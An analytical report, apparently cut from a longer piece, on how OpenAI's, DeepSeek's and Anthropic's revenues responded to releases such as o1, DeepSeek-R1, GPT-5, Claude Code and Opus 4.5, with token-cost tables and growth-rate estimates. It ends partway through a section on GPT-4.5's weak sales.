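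These estimates exclude Apple's and Google's fees. They cover only phone subscriptions, so they may include some buyers who would otherwise have subscribed on a computer. A new subscriber pays for a full month at once, so a rush of sign-ups makes revenue spike on the first day. Only renewals in June and July would show how many subscribers stayed.

With those reservations, revenue on phones rose less than a day after the release, even though the release barely moved the index. The paywall probably helped, as it had with GPT-4. But an extra $5.8 million a month is about $70 million a year, or 2 per cent of the $3.4 billion run rate reported in June. No company-wide figure from 2024 was precise enough to show an increase that small.

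## How did revenue and usage respond to reasoning models, from o1 to DeepSeek-R1?

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. Epoch AI gives it an ECI score of 135.8, nearly 6 points above the best model then on sale. The best score had risen by less than 4 points in the previous eighteen months. If revenue follows capability within a few months, OpenAI's revenue growth should have picked up that winter.

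OpenAI's revenue did not grow faster in the months after o1's release. It had grown by about 9 per cent a month from the end of 2023 to the day of the release, when the run rate was $4 billion. By the end of 2024 the run rate was $5 billion according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025), or $5.5 billion according to DealStreetAsia's *OpenAI's annualised revenue hits $10b, up from $5.5b in Dec 2024*, which implies growth of between 6 and 9 per cent a month. Revenue growth did speed up in 2025, but by then OpenAI had also released an image generator and gained several hundred million users.

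### More questions and longer answers

A reasoning model can raise revenue in two ways. Customers may send it more work because its answers are better, as with any improved model. It also uses more tokens per answer because it writes out its working first, and developers charge the same price per token for the working as for the answer. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) compared models with and without reasoning on seven benchmarks and found that the working often makes up most of the cost.

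Suppose a firm sends GPT-4o 100,000 questions a month, each 1,000 tokens long, and gets 500-token answers. At GPT-4o's late-2024 prices of $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the firm pays $750 a month. It then switches to a reasoning model with the same prices, which writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer. The monthly bill rises to $2,750 for the same number of questions. If the firm then sends 50 per cent more questions because the answers are better, the bill reaches $4,125.

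The working has therefore added $2,000 and the extra questions $1,375. Without the working, the extra questions would have added only $375, because the two effects multiply.

Reasoning models' per-token prices differed from GPT-4o's. The table below applies the prices listed in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) for o1-preview and for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese rival released in January 2025.

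| Model | Price per million tokens (read / written) | Questions a month | Tokens written per question | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $2.50 / $10 | 100,000 | 500 | $750 |
| Imagined reasoning model | $2.50 / $10 | 100,000 | 2,500 | $2,750 |
| The same model, more questions | $2.50 / $10 | 150,000 | 2,500 | $4,125 |
| o1-preview | $15 / $60 | 100,000 | 2,500 | $16,500 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $0.55 / $2.19 | 100,000 | 2,500 | $603 |

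The firm would pay OpenAI 22 times as much for o1-preview to answer the same questions as it had paid for GPT-4o. It would pay less for DeepSeek-R1 than it had for GPT-4o, even though R1 generated five times as many tokens. Longer answers raise revenue only if the price per token doesn't fall enough to offset the extra tokens.

Reasoning tokens also raise revenue only from customers who pay by the token. In OpenAI's subscription business, which was most of the company, they just added costs. API customers, meanwhile, have a reason to limit reasoning. Wani and colleagues found that it helped most on tasks where each step depends on the one before, such as competition mathematics and programming, and helped little on questions that mainly test knowledge. Raising the reasoning setting of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from high to its highest level improved its accuracy on a set of graduate-level science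 questions by only 0.3 percentage points.

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models handled a negligible share of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 and more than half by late that year. These shares give some idea of how much the longer answers mattered in practice, but they count every token that passed through a reasoning model, including the customer's own prompt. The increase was also partly due to most leading new models being able to reason by then.

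The average answer on OpenRouter grew from about 150 tokens to 400, mostly because models wrote out their reasoning. The average prompt grew more, from about 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000. At GPT-4o's prices, a typical request would have risen from about half a cent to 1.9 cents, with longer prompts accounting for about four-fifths of the increase. Discounts for repeated text would reduce that share. Aubakirova and colleagues trace the longer prompts mainly to programming, where customers send the model large amounts of existing code.

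### Eleven months of releases

The best ECI score rose 20 points between the day before o1-preview's release and the release of GPT-5, much faster than in the GPT-4 period. The main releases were six weeks to four months apart.

| Date | Release | ECI score | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | 135.8 | $15 / $60 per million tokens through the API |
| 5 December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | Unlimited use with the new ChatGPT Pro plan, at $200 a month |
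| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 139.7 | Free in DeepSeek's app, $0.55 / $2.19 through the API |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | Open to paying ChatGPT subscribers from the first day; API price cut by 80 per cent by July |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | Available to every ChatGPT user, including free ones |

OpenAI also released o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model with a score of 141.5, on 31 January 2025. In early February it added deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, at first only for Pro subscribers. The o1 row uses the day ChatGPT subscribers got the model, as Fortune (2024) reported, which is twelve days before Epoch AI's date.

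### The $200 subscription

ChatGPT Pro produced the fastest documented revenue response to a reasoning model. By 1 January 2025, less than four weeks after launch, it brought in nearly 5.8 per cent of OpenAI's consumer sales from 0.7 per cent of paying customers, according to card-spending data in Earnest Analytics' *ChatGPT Pro sales are off to a strong start in 2025*. The Information conservatively estimated that Pro made at least $25 million a month, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Pro generates at least $25 million per month for OpenAI*.

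The two sources are roughly consistent. OpenAI had 15.5 million paying subscribers at the end of 2024, and if 0.7 per cent of them paid $200 a month, they brought in about $22 million a month.

OpenAI was earning about $300 million a year from Pro within weeks, or 5 to 6 per cent of its total revenue. Not all of this revenue was new, since anyone who upgraded from the $20 plan added only $180 a month. It also wasn't all due to o1, because Pro gave subscribers more access to OpenAI's video generator, Sora. Still, o1 could hardly have raised subscription revenue so quickly without the new plan.

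Altman wrote in early January that OpenAI was losing money on Pro because people used it more than the company had expected (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says he’s losing money on OpenAI’s $200-per-month subscriptions*).

### What raised OpenAI's revenue in 2025?

OpenAI's run rate grew 12 to 14 per cent a month from the start of 2025, reaching $10 billion in June and $13 billion in August. If it had kept growing at 9 per cent a month, as it did before o1-preview, it would have reached about $10 billion by mid-August. Roughly $3 billion of the August run rate is therefore above the earlier trend. That estimate is fragile because it depends on a few rounded numbers, and Epoch AI's single growth rate fits the whole period almost as well.

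The number of users grew about as fast as revenue. ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users in December 2024 and 400 million in February, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI's weekly active users surpass 400 million*, and more than 700 million in August. If the December run rate was $5.5 billion, OpenAI earned about $18 a year per weekly user then and about $19 in August. User growth alone would therefore account for nearly all of the rise in revenue.

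That average includes both paying and free users, and most were free. New users are probably less likely to pay than early ones, so the average could stay constant even if existing users were spending more. Reasoning models may also have attracted some of the new users. But OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, attributed the growth mainly to word of mouth as people discovered uses for ChatGPT, according to Economy Middle East.

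Image generation is the best-known rival explanation. In late March, OpenAI added a new image generator, which needed no reasoning model, to GPT-4o. People then filled social media with pictures in the style of the Japanese film company Studio Ghibli. Goldman (2025) reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users by 1 April, up from 400 million in February.

The image generator came too late to explain most of the growth in the first quarter of 2025, since it was available only for the last few days. ChatGPT's paying subscribers rose from 15.5 million to more than 20 million in those three months, and monthly revenue from them rose from $333 million to $415 million, according to figures from The Information in AIN's *OpenAI's revenue from ChatGPT grew 30% in three months* (2025). Those figures, which exclude Pro and company plans, give an increase in revenue of 25 per cent, not the 30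 per cent in the title. The increase added about $1 billion to the annual run rate.

The same figures provide little evidence that reasoning models sped up revenue growth. Revenue from ordinary subscriptions grew by less than 8 per cent a month in the quarter when o3-mini came out, no faster than OpenAI's total revenue had grown in 2024. Any acceleration that winter must have come from Pro, company plans or the API.

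API use of reasoning models rose. Lightcap told reporters in February that developer traffic had doubled in six months and that traffic to the reasoning model had grown fivefold. The fivefold increase is hard to interpret because OpenAI had no reasoning model on sale six months earlier. Reasoning traffic also started from a small base, and the API brought in only about a quarter of OpenAI's revenue in 2024.

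Only the roughly $300 million from Pro can be tied to reasoning with much confidence, and the December run rate already included some of that. API sales would add an unknown amount. Reasoning could have contributed a good deal more by keeping subscribers who would otherwise have left for a rival, but no public data measures this. Growth in users is the simpler explanation for most of the $8 billion rise.

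### Few people chose a reasoning model

Until August 2025, ChatGPT users who wanted a reasoning model had to pick it from a menu. On 10 August, three days after GPT-5's release, Altman said that the share of Plus subscribers using reasoning on a given day had risen from 7 per cent to 24 per cent, and the share of free users from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent. Willison (2025) remarked that the earlier figures showed how few people had used the menu to move up from GPT-4o.

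GPT-5 made the choice automatically, answering easy questions quickly and taking longer over hard ones (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑5*, 2025). The jump among Plus subscribers is the better evidence that the menu had been an obstacle, because they were already paying for access to reasoning models. Free users had little or no access before GPT-5, which Fortune (2025) described as the first reasoning model open to them.

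Most Plus subscribers had therefore gone nearly eleven months without using the new capability on a typical day, even though their subscription included it. Reasoning probably hadn't brought many of them to ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 had a similarly slow start before ChatGPT.

Revenue did not rise in proportion to the sudden increase in use. Free users still paid nothing and Plus subscribers still paid $20, but OpenAI had to supply more computing for each of them. Dataconomy (2025) reported that Altman warned of trade-offs between ChatGPT and the API, and between existing and new users.

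API customers responded to GPT-5 within a day. Altman wrote on 8 August that API traffic had about doubled in 24 hours, according to 9to5Mac (2025). Some of the increase presumably came from developers testing the model, and Altman gave no later figure to show whether it lasted. GPT-5 can explain little of the $13 billion run rate in August, because almost all the growth since January came before its release.

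### DeepSeek-R1's week of fame

DeepSeek, an AI developer affiliated with a Chinese hedge fund, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 scored 3 points below o1 on the ECI and 4 points above o1-preview, and its API price was about 1/27 of o1-preview's. Anyone could use R1 for free in DeepSeek's app or on its website. DeepSeek also published the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so other companies could run R1 on their own machines and sell access to it.

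Ordinary users took about a week to notice R1. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US App Store by 27 January. Chinese chatbots' share of visits to the main chatbot websites rose from 2 or 3 per cent in 2024 to 13 per cent in February, according to Conversable Economist (2026).

Investors reacted at the same time. Shares in Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, fell by 17 per cent on Monday 27 January. This reduced the company's value by nearly $600 billion, as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) noted. An index of semiconductor companies fell by 9 per cent, but the S&P 500 lost only 1.5 per cent.

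Taboga argues that investors responded mainly to DeepSeek's claims about cost. If a company could train and run a model like R1 so cheaply, AI developers might need far fewer chips than analysts had assumed. The share prices reflected expectations about future spending and did not measure DeepSeek's own sales. The feared drop in chip demand did not follow, and Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later.

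### How much did R1 earn?

About six weeks after releasing R1, DeepSeek published an unusually detailed estimate of one day's revenue and costs. That day, R1 and V3, its cheaper model without reasoning, processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. At R1's prices, those tokens would have brought in $562,027, compared with $87,072 to rent the chips. The News International's *DeepSeek boasts 545% daily profitability potential* puts that revenue at just over $200 million a year.

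DeepSeek stressed that its actual revenue was substantially lower than the theoretical figure. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* explained that the app and website were free, V3 cost less than R1, and API customers got a discount at night. Even the theoretical figure was only about 4 per cent of OpenAI's run rate at the start of the year, although DeepSeek had just had the most popular app in the United States.

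Price accounts for much of the gap. At o1-preview's prices, and without any discount for repeated text, the same day's tokens would have cost customers about $19 million, or $7 billion a year, which is more than OpenAI was earning from all its products. Customers would have bought far fewer tokens at those prices, and most app users would have bought none.

Use of DeepSeek's own service soon declined. By July, its share of app traffic had fallen and its website had fewer visits than at R1's release, according to *DeepSeek Debrief* (Zhou, Kourabi and Patel, 2025). In *DeepSeek in China Plummets to 3% Usage Rate*, the Asia Business Daily reported that DeepSeek's usage share had fallen from 7.2 per cent to about 3 per cent. Average monthly downloads had dropped by more than 72 per cent from about 81 million in the first quarter.

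Use of R1 and V3 kept growing, but on other companies' servers, where Zhou and colleagues found it had risen nearly twentyfold since R1's release. DeepSeek kept its prices low partly by making users wait many seconds for the first word of an answer and by limiting how much text the model could process at once. Microsoft charged two and a half times as much for R1, but its answers began 25 seconds sooner.

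Zhou and colleagues think DeepSeek chose this to save scarce chips for research, and that it had little interest in earning money from users. If so, R1 is weak evidence of how much a developer that wanted revenue could have earned from the same model. The published weights would still have limited that revenue, because any host could undercut a high price.

According to OpenRouter's records, DeepSeek's models processed 14.4 trillion tokens on the platform between November 2024 and November 2025, more than any other developer's open-weight models. Even if every token had been billed at DeepSeek's own price for R1 output, customers would have paid about $31 million, and part of that would have gone to other companies hosting the models.

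### Did R1 slow its rivals' growth?

R1 had no visible effect on OpenAI's revenue growth, which was faster in the seven months after R1's release than in most of 2024. ChatGPT also gained more than 4 million paying subscribers in the quarter when DeepSeek's free app was most popular.

Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's run rate tripled from $1 billion in December 2024 to $3 billion in May 2025. The run rate reached $5 billion by July. The possible slowdown that Epoch AI found in July came about six months after R1. But because of the long gap in reports before January 2025, there is little to compare Anthropic's later growth with, and the company might have grown even faster without R1.

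Usage on OpenRouter shows a similar pattern. Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 64 per cent of the platform's tokens in the week of R1's release and 62 per cent a year later, while their weekly volume grew more than thirteenfold. Their share then fell to 23 per cent by July 2026, so cheap open-weight models may have taken business from them more than a year after R1's release.

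R1 could also have reduced its rivals' revenue by pushing them to lower their prices. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* reports that OpenAI cut prices twice within days of the release. By July, OpenAI had reduced the price of its flagship model by 80 per cent. Competition from R1 probably contributed to the cuts, though OpenAI may have made some of them anyway as its models became cheaper to run.

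Some customers did leave Anthropic. Lindy, a start-up, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. A loss of that size would not show up in Anthropic's revenue run rate, which the company and the press rounded to the nearest billion.

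## How quickly did coding agents raise revenue?

Anthropic's run rate rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, much faster than OpenAI's rose after GPT-4 or o1. The increase began soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. Programmers could use the model through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which reads a company's code, edits files, runs tests and prepares the changes for review. As Sacra notes, an agent can call the model many times during a single task, so a customer's bill can grow substantially even if the customer adds no users.

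### Releases and revenue since 2024

Press coverage of Anthropic's prospectus gives enough totals to work out its revenue for every quarter since late 2024. Hindustan Times (2026) put revenue for the first quarter of 2025 at $376 million. Financial Express gave $1,163 million for the first half of 2025 and $4,585 million for the full year, and Sacra gave $2,545 million for the first nine months. The other quarters of 2025 can be found by subtraction. Rai reported in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times that of the last quarter of 2024, which puts revenue for that last quarter of 2024 at about $197 million.

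The table lists only the releases that matter most for coding.

| Period | Release | Recognised revenue ($ million) | Growth on previous quarter | Reported run rate ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to September 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | 189 | | |
| October to December 2024 | | 197 | | 1 (December) |
| January to March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code preview (February) | 376 | 91% | 2 (end of March) |
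| April to June 2025 | Claude 4 and general release of Claude Code (May) | 787 | 109% | 3 (end of May) |
| July to September 2025 | | 1,382 | 76% | 4 (July), over 5 (August) |
| October to December 2025 | Opus 4.5 (24 November) | 2,040 | 48% | 9 (end of December) |
| January to March 2026 | Opus 4.6 (5 February) | 4,731 | 132% | 14 (12 February) |
| April to June 2026 | | 11,555 | 144% | Over 30 (6 April), over 47 (May) |

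*Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) gives the July run rate, and *A new Anthropic report shows where AI is spreading fastest* (Windows Central) gives the August one. Another report put the run rate at $5 billion by July, so the July figure could be off by a few weeks' growth.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the first year of Claude Code

After Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, makers of code editors such as Cursor built it into their products. Programmers could ask for changes inside the editor, and the editor's maker paid Anthropic for the tokens. Press reports from this period have a 15-month gap in figures for Anthropic's revenue, which the accounts partly fill. Revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024, with slightly more than half of the 2024 total coming in the last three months.

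Steady growth would have produced the same total as the apparent jump after Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If revenue had grown by 89 per cent in every quarter of 2024, the four quarters would have been about $29 million, $55 million, $104 million and $197 million, which add up to the reported figure. Revenue grew by 91 per cent in the next quarter, so Anthropic may have been growing at one very fast rate since before Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A flat spring followed by a leap in the autumn would also fit the accounts, so they neither show nor rule out a response to the model.

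Anthropic's monthly revenue growth rose slightly after it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a preview of Claude Code in February 2025, from 24 per cent in the first quarter to 28 per cent in the second. Mediafax's *Anthropic explodează* (2025), a Romanian news report from May, called code generation a key factor in Anthropic's sales. The timing is consistent with a lag of a few months between release and revenue, though one or two large new customers could have caused the same increase.

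Windows Central reported that Claude Code's usage rose more than tenfold within a few months of its general release in May. Its run rate had passed $1 billion by early December, about six months after the release, according to vc.ru's *Anthropic заявила о прогнозируемой годовой выручке в $1 млрд от Claude Code*. But Anthropic's total run rate rose by $6 billion between the end of May and the end of December, so Claude Code accounted for roughly a sixth of the increase. The company's overall growth rate fell despite Claude Code's growth.

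### The slowdown before the surge

Revenue growth slowed in the second half of 2025. Epoch AI had found only weak evidence of a break in July, based on press reports, but the accounts are a separate source and make the slowdown much more certain. Revenue grew by 109 per cent in the second quarter, 76 per cent in the third and 48 per cent in the fourth. Over a full year, those rates would have produced 19-fold, 9.5-fold and 4.7-fold growth. Epoch AI's estimate for the months after July, sevenfold a year, lies between the last two.

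Quarterly totals are too coarse to confirm that the slowdown began in July. Comparing the second quarter with the third measures growth from roughly mid-May to mid-August, so the slowdown could have begun about a month earlier or later.

The surge of 2026 was therefore a reversal. At its late-2025 growth rate, Anthropic would have earned about $3.0 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $4.4 billion in the second. It earned $8.8 billion more than that over the two quarters, which is over half of its revenue for the period. Anthropic doesn't seem to have expected this. Epoch AI cited reports that the company was projecting at most fourfold growth for 2026, to about $18 billion, but it earned $16.3 billion in the first six months.

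### Dating the response to Opus 4.5

Run rates divide the period more finely than the accounts do. The ranges below reflect months for which only an approximate date is public.

| Interval | Run rate ($ billion) | Growth a month |
|---|---|---|
| End of December 2024 to end of March 2025 | 1 to 2 | 26% |
| End of March to end of May 2025 | 2 to 3 | 22% |
| End of May to July 2025 | 3 to 4 | 15–33% |
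| July to end of December 2025 | 4 to 9 | 14–18% |
| End of December 2025 to 12 February 2026 | 9 to 14 | 37% |
| 12 February to 6 April 2026 | 14 to 30 | 55% |
| 6 April to May 2026 | 30 to 47 | About 30–70% |

The first interval with clearly faster growth ended on 12 February, 80 days after the release of Opus 4.5. The lag to the first visible change was therefore at most about eleven weeks.

Anthropic's sales growth probably took more than two or three weeks to speed up after Opus 4.5 went on sale. Revenue in the last quarter of 2025 came to an annual rate of about $8.1 billion, which reflects sales around the middle of November. The year-end run rate of $9 billion covers the last 28 days of December, if Anthropic used its usual formula, and so reflects sales around 18 December. Between those two dates sales grew by about 11 per cent a month, no faster than in the autumn. If growth had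 jumped to 37 per cent a month on the day Opus 4.5 went on sale, the year-end run rate would have been about $10.6 billion. Anthropic gave the figure as "approximately $9 billion", and rounding is very unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

Businesses presumably use coding agents less in the last week of December because of Christmas. That would have lowered the year-end run rate, hiding some early growth and making January's growth look faster than it was.

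The best single guess assumes that the run rate grew by 16 per cent a month until some date and then by 55 per cent a month, as it did between February and April. On that assumption, growth must have sped up around 19 January for the run rate to rise from $9 billion to $14 billion by 12 February. A 28-day run rate reflects sales about two weeks earlier on average, so sales themselves would have sped up around 5 January, six weeks after the release. If growth rose to only 37 per cent a month at first, sales would have sped up earlier, around 18 December. The plausible range is about three to eleven weeks after the release.

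Dating each run rate to the middle of its 28-day window, as before, and assuming smooth growth in between gives estimated sales of about $4.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026, close to the $4.73 billion Anthropic recognised in its accounts.

Opus 4.6 probably did not cause the first acceleration. Anthropic released it on 5 February, so it was on sale for eight of the 28 days used to calculate the 12 February run rate. At the old growth rate, the run rate would have reached about $11 billion by then. To raise it to $14 billion, Opus 4.6 would have had to nearly double daily sales starting on the day of its release.

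Anthropic's revenue rose by $38 billion between December and May, but it took until early April, nineteen weeks after Opus 4.5 went on sale, for half of that rise to arrive. By then customers also had Opus 4.6, which accounts for some of the April revenue. A shortage of computing power may also have delayed some of Anthropic's winter sales.

### How much of the surge was Claude Code?

In its funding announcement of 12 February, Anthropic (2026) put Claude Code's run rate at more than $2.5 billion, over twice its level at the start of the year. That is 18 per cent of the company's $14 billion run rate. Claude Code had already passed $1 billion by early December, so its level at the start of the year must have been between $1 billion and about $1.25 billion. It added $1.25 billion to $1.5 billion in six weeks, or 25 to 30 per cent of Anthropic's total increase.

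Claude Code's share looks larger when measured against the earlier trend. The total run rate on 12 February was about $3 billion higher than it would have been at the old growth rate, and Claude Code's own acceleration accounts for between a third and a little under half of that difference.

VentureBeat called Anthropic's growth, to a remarkable degree, "a single-product story", and an analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* named Claude Code as the biggest catalyst. Claude Code may well have been the biggest single catalyst, but most of the increase came from Anthropic's other revenue. Growth in that revenue also sped up, from at most 18 per cent a month in late 2025 to about 30 per cent a month in the six weeks to 12 February.

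Coding agents probably contributed more to Anthropic's revenue growth than Claude Code's $2.5 billion figure shows. When a programmer uses Claude through another company's editor, Anthropic earns API revenue that isn't counted in that figure. It isn't clear from the accounts how much API revenue comes from this kind of coding. The $2.5 billion figure also predates most of the surge, since the run rate more than tripled between 12 February and May.

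The prospectus has one later comparison, which covers Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's plan for large organisations, in the third quarter of 2026. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 高付费客户超 1.19 万家，净收入留存率达 900%* (2026), those who used Claude Code and ranked in the top 5 per cent by spending paid about 20 times as much a month as the average for those who did not use it. This is often shortened to "Claude Code customers spend 20 times as much", which omits that the figure covers only top spenders on one plan. The IT之家 article calls both groups customers. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) calls them users, and the average of less than $75 a month for those who did not use Claude Code makes sense only for individual people.

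A heavy Claude Code user would then cost an employer up to $1,500 a month, and five such users would cost as much as a hundred colleagues who don't use it. This shows how concentrated the spending is, but it is little evidence of what happens when an ordinary employee gets Claude Code, because it compares the heaviest spenders in one group with the average of another. Even without Claude Code, the top 5 per cent of spenders would spend well above the average.

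### Did agents cross a threshold?

If agents did cross a critical threshold around the time of Opus 4.5, as You and Bye suggest, a small improvement could have been enough, because an agent works through a series of steps and one uncorrected mistake can spoil the result.

Demand could leap even though Opus 4.5's ECI score was unremarkable, because a small gain in reliability per step can make an agent much more useful. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, mistakes are independent, and the agent can't repair them. An agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time finishes about 36 per cent of tasks correctly. At 99 per cent per step, it finishes 82 per cent. Suppose also that each finished task saves a programmer $100 of work, and each attempt costs $35 in tokens and checking, whether or not it succeeds. After those costs, the weaker agent saves less than $1 per attempt, so hardly anyone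 would use it, while the better one saves about $47.

If this is right, the early growth should have come largely from new users who had not found agents worthwhile before. The figures Anthropic published in February fit that. Weekly users of Claude Code had doubled since 1 January and its revenue had slightly more than doubled, so revenue per user had hardly changed. VentureBeat reported that business subscriptions had quadrupled over the same weeks.

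Anthropic's staff can use Claude without a sales call or procurement review. Rai reported that their Claude use, valued at customer prices, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. In April it exceeded the company's monthly staff costs, excluding shares. These figures are consistent with Claude becoming much more useful, but employees who pay nothing for tokens may also use them on work of little value.

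You and Bye offer the threshold as one of several possible readings and don't test it against data on how often agents succeeded at customers' tasks. If coding agents follow the precedent of ChatGPT, their revenue growth would slow as the market filled up, unless agents crossed another threshold in time. You and Bye give large projects and office work outside programming as examples of what might come next.

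### Better tools and new budgets

Better software around the model could also have raised revenue. Claude Code had been generally available for six months before Opus 4.5, and Anthropic's growth slowed during those months, so the tool alone was not enough. It probably helped revenue respond faster to Opus 4.5, because customers already had accounts and were used to handing work to an agent.

One new tool did arrive at the right time: Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that can read files and operate other applications, which Anthropic released as a preview in January 2026. According to the prospectus, as quoted by Rijo, its early adoption was faster than Claude Code's at the same stage. But Claude Code took about nine months from its preview to reach $1 billion a year, so Cowork would have had to grow many times faster to explain much of a $38 billion rise in five months.

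Two facts weaken the case that new-year budgets caused the acceleration, although it began around January, when many companies get new money for software. Anthropic's growth in the first quarter of 2025 was almost the same as the steady pace that fits 2024, with no sign of a January effect. A new budget would also be more likely to produce one step up than growth that was still accelerating in March.

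OpenAI also sells to businesses, so its revenue is another check on whether a general increase in corporate AI budgets explains Anthropic's growth. You and Bye put the two companies' combined run rate at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and around $55 billion at the end of March. Subtracting Anthropic's share leaves about $21 billion and $25 billion for OpenAI, a rise of about 19 per cent, while Anthropic's run rate more than tripled. You and Bye warn against taking calculations from these figures literally, and OpenAI depends more on consumers. Even so, a general increase in budgets should have raised OpenAI's revenue by more than that.

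Anthropic may also have taken business from OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April, according to data from Ramp, which provides company payment cards. But customers switching from OpenAI can't explain most of the surge, because OpenAI's revenue kept growing and Anthropic added about as much in three months as OpenAI had been earning in a year.

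### Higher prices and the fashion for using tokens

By spring, two pricing changes were also adding to revenue. Willison, in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, noted that both companies released frontier models with higher API prices in April and were moving large customers from steep discounts to those prices. These changes came three months too late to have started the acceleration, but they may explain some of the 144 per cent growth in the second quarter. Willison suspects the companies felt able to charge more because coding agents had become something businesses badly wanted. If so, the higher prices were partly an effect of the better models.

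The other cause was "tokenmaxxing", a short-lived fashion for using as many tokens as possible, as if that measured productivity. Hindustan Times reported that companies have since watched their AI spending more closely and put limits on their engineers. An AI consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. The story is second-hand, and Axios did not name the client. If it is true, the mistake added around $6 billion to Anthropic's run rate for a few weeks, more than the company's total run rate the previous August.

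Waste on that scale would matter most if a few giant customers had produced the surge. Hindustan Times reported that Meta and Microsoft had spent billions of dollars on Anthropic's technology. According to Sacra's figures, the five largest customers supplied about 25 per cent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and 21 per cent in the third quarter. If they were the same five throughout, a rough estimate is that they supplied $4.7 billion, or 29 per cent, in the first half. That would leave $11.5 billion from other customers, compared with the roughly $7.5 billion Anthropic would have earned from all its customers at the growth rate of late 2025.

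So the surge was not limited to a handful of careless buyers, but smaller companies could have copied them, and no public figure separates useful tokens from wasted ones. In January and early February, Claude Code's revenue grew in step with its number of users, which would be unlikely if existing users were burning tokens for show. There is no such breakdown for April and May, when waste is most likely to have inflated the figures. Growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, possibly because customers were cutting waste or, as Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) suggests, because demand for Claude Code was nearing saturation.

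## Which frontier releases brought little revenue, and why?

Measuring the revenue lag only for releases that sold well gives an average that is too short and overstates how reliably capability turns into sales. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 are natural cases to study because revenue rose after them, so a sample of only such releases would have this bias.

To avoid choosing failures by reputation, this section counts a release as a commercial failure if it had strong benchmark results or took a record training effort, but then had low or short-lived paid use. Models that developers withheld for safety reasons don't count, because nobody could buy them. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Meta's Llama 4, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 qualify, some more clearly than others, and DeepSeek-R1 probably does too. These well-known cases can't show how often frontier releases fail, since nobody reports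 on the sales of models that attracted no attention.

### GPT-4.5 and its price

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, on 27 February 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* lists an API price of $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. These prices were 30 times GPT-4o's for input and 15 times for output.

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o in several of OpenAI's own tests, published in *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025). It answered 62.5 per cent of a set of short factual questions correctly, compared with 38.2 per cent for GPT-4o. Testers preferred its answers 57 to 63 per cent of the time, depending on the type of question. That is a clear lead, but about two times in five they did not prefer the far more expensive model. Reasoning models also did much better than GPT-4.5 on some of the work that businesses pay for. The small o3-mini solved 61 per cent of a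 set of programming tasks, compared with 38 per cent for GPT-4.5.

When OpenAI released GPT-4.5, it called the model "not a replacement for GPT‑4o" and wrote that it was already considering whether to keep it in the API. According to Quartz, Altman said the company was out of GPUs, the chips that run AI models, so ChatGPT Pro subscribers got access first and Plus subscribers had to wait.

On 14 April, 46 days after releasing GPT-4.5, OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 and announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from the API on 14 July. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, it was doing so because the new model was as good or better on many key capabilities, cost much less and responded faster. The removal date limited API sales of GPT-4.5 to four and a half months.

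Some API customers wanted to keep GPT-4.5. One wrote in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14* that they would pay even more for it and did not mind the slower answers. OpenAI's own results partly support this preference, since GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4.1 on five of six instruction-following tests and tied on the sixth. Evidently too few customers felt this way to justify the hardware, though OpenAI does not appear to have published the model's revenue.

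### How a better model can lose on cost per task

Buyers care about price per token mainly because it affects the cost of a finished job. Suppose a firm wants a model to fix software bugs, and each attempt takes 20,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens. We can use OpenAI's scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, as an estimate of the success rate. The last column adds $5 for a programmer to check each attempt, whether or not it worked.

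| Model | Token cost per attempt | Problems solved | Token cost per solved problem | Cost per solved problem with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | $1.80 | 38.0% | $4.74 | $17.89 |
| GPT-4o | $0.07 | 33.2% | $0.21 | $15.27 |
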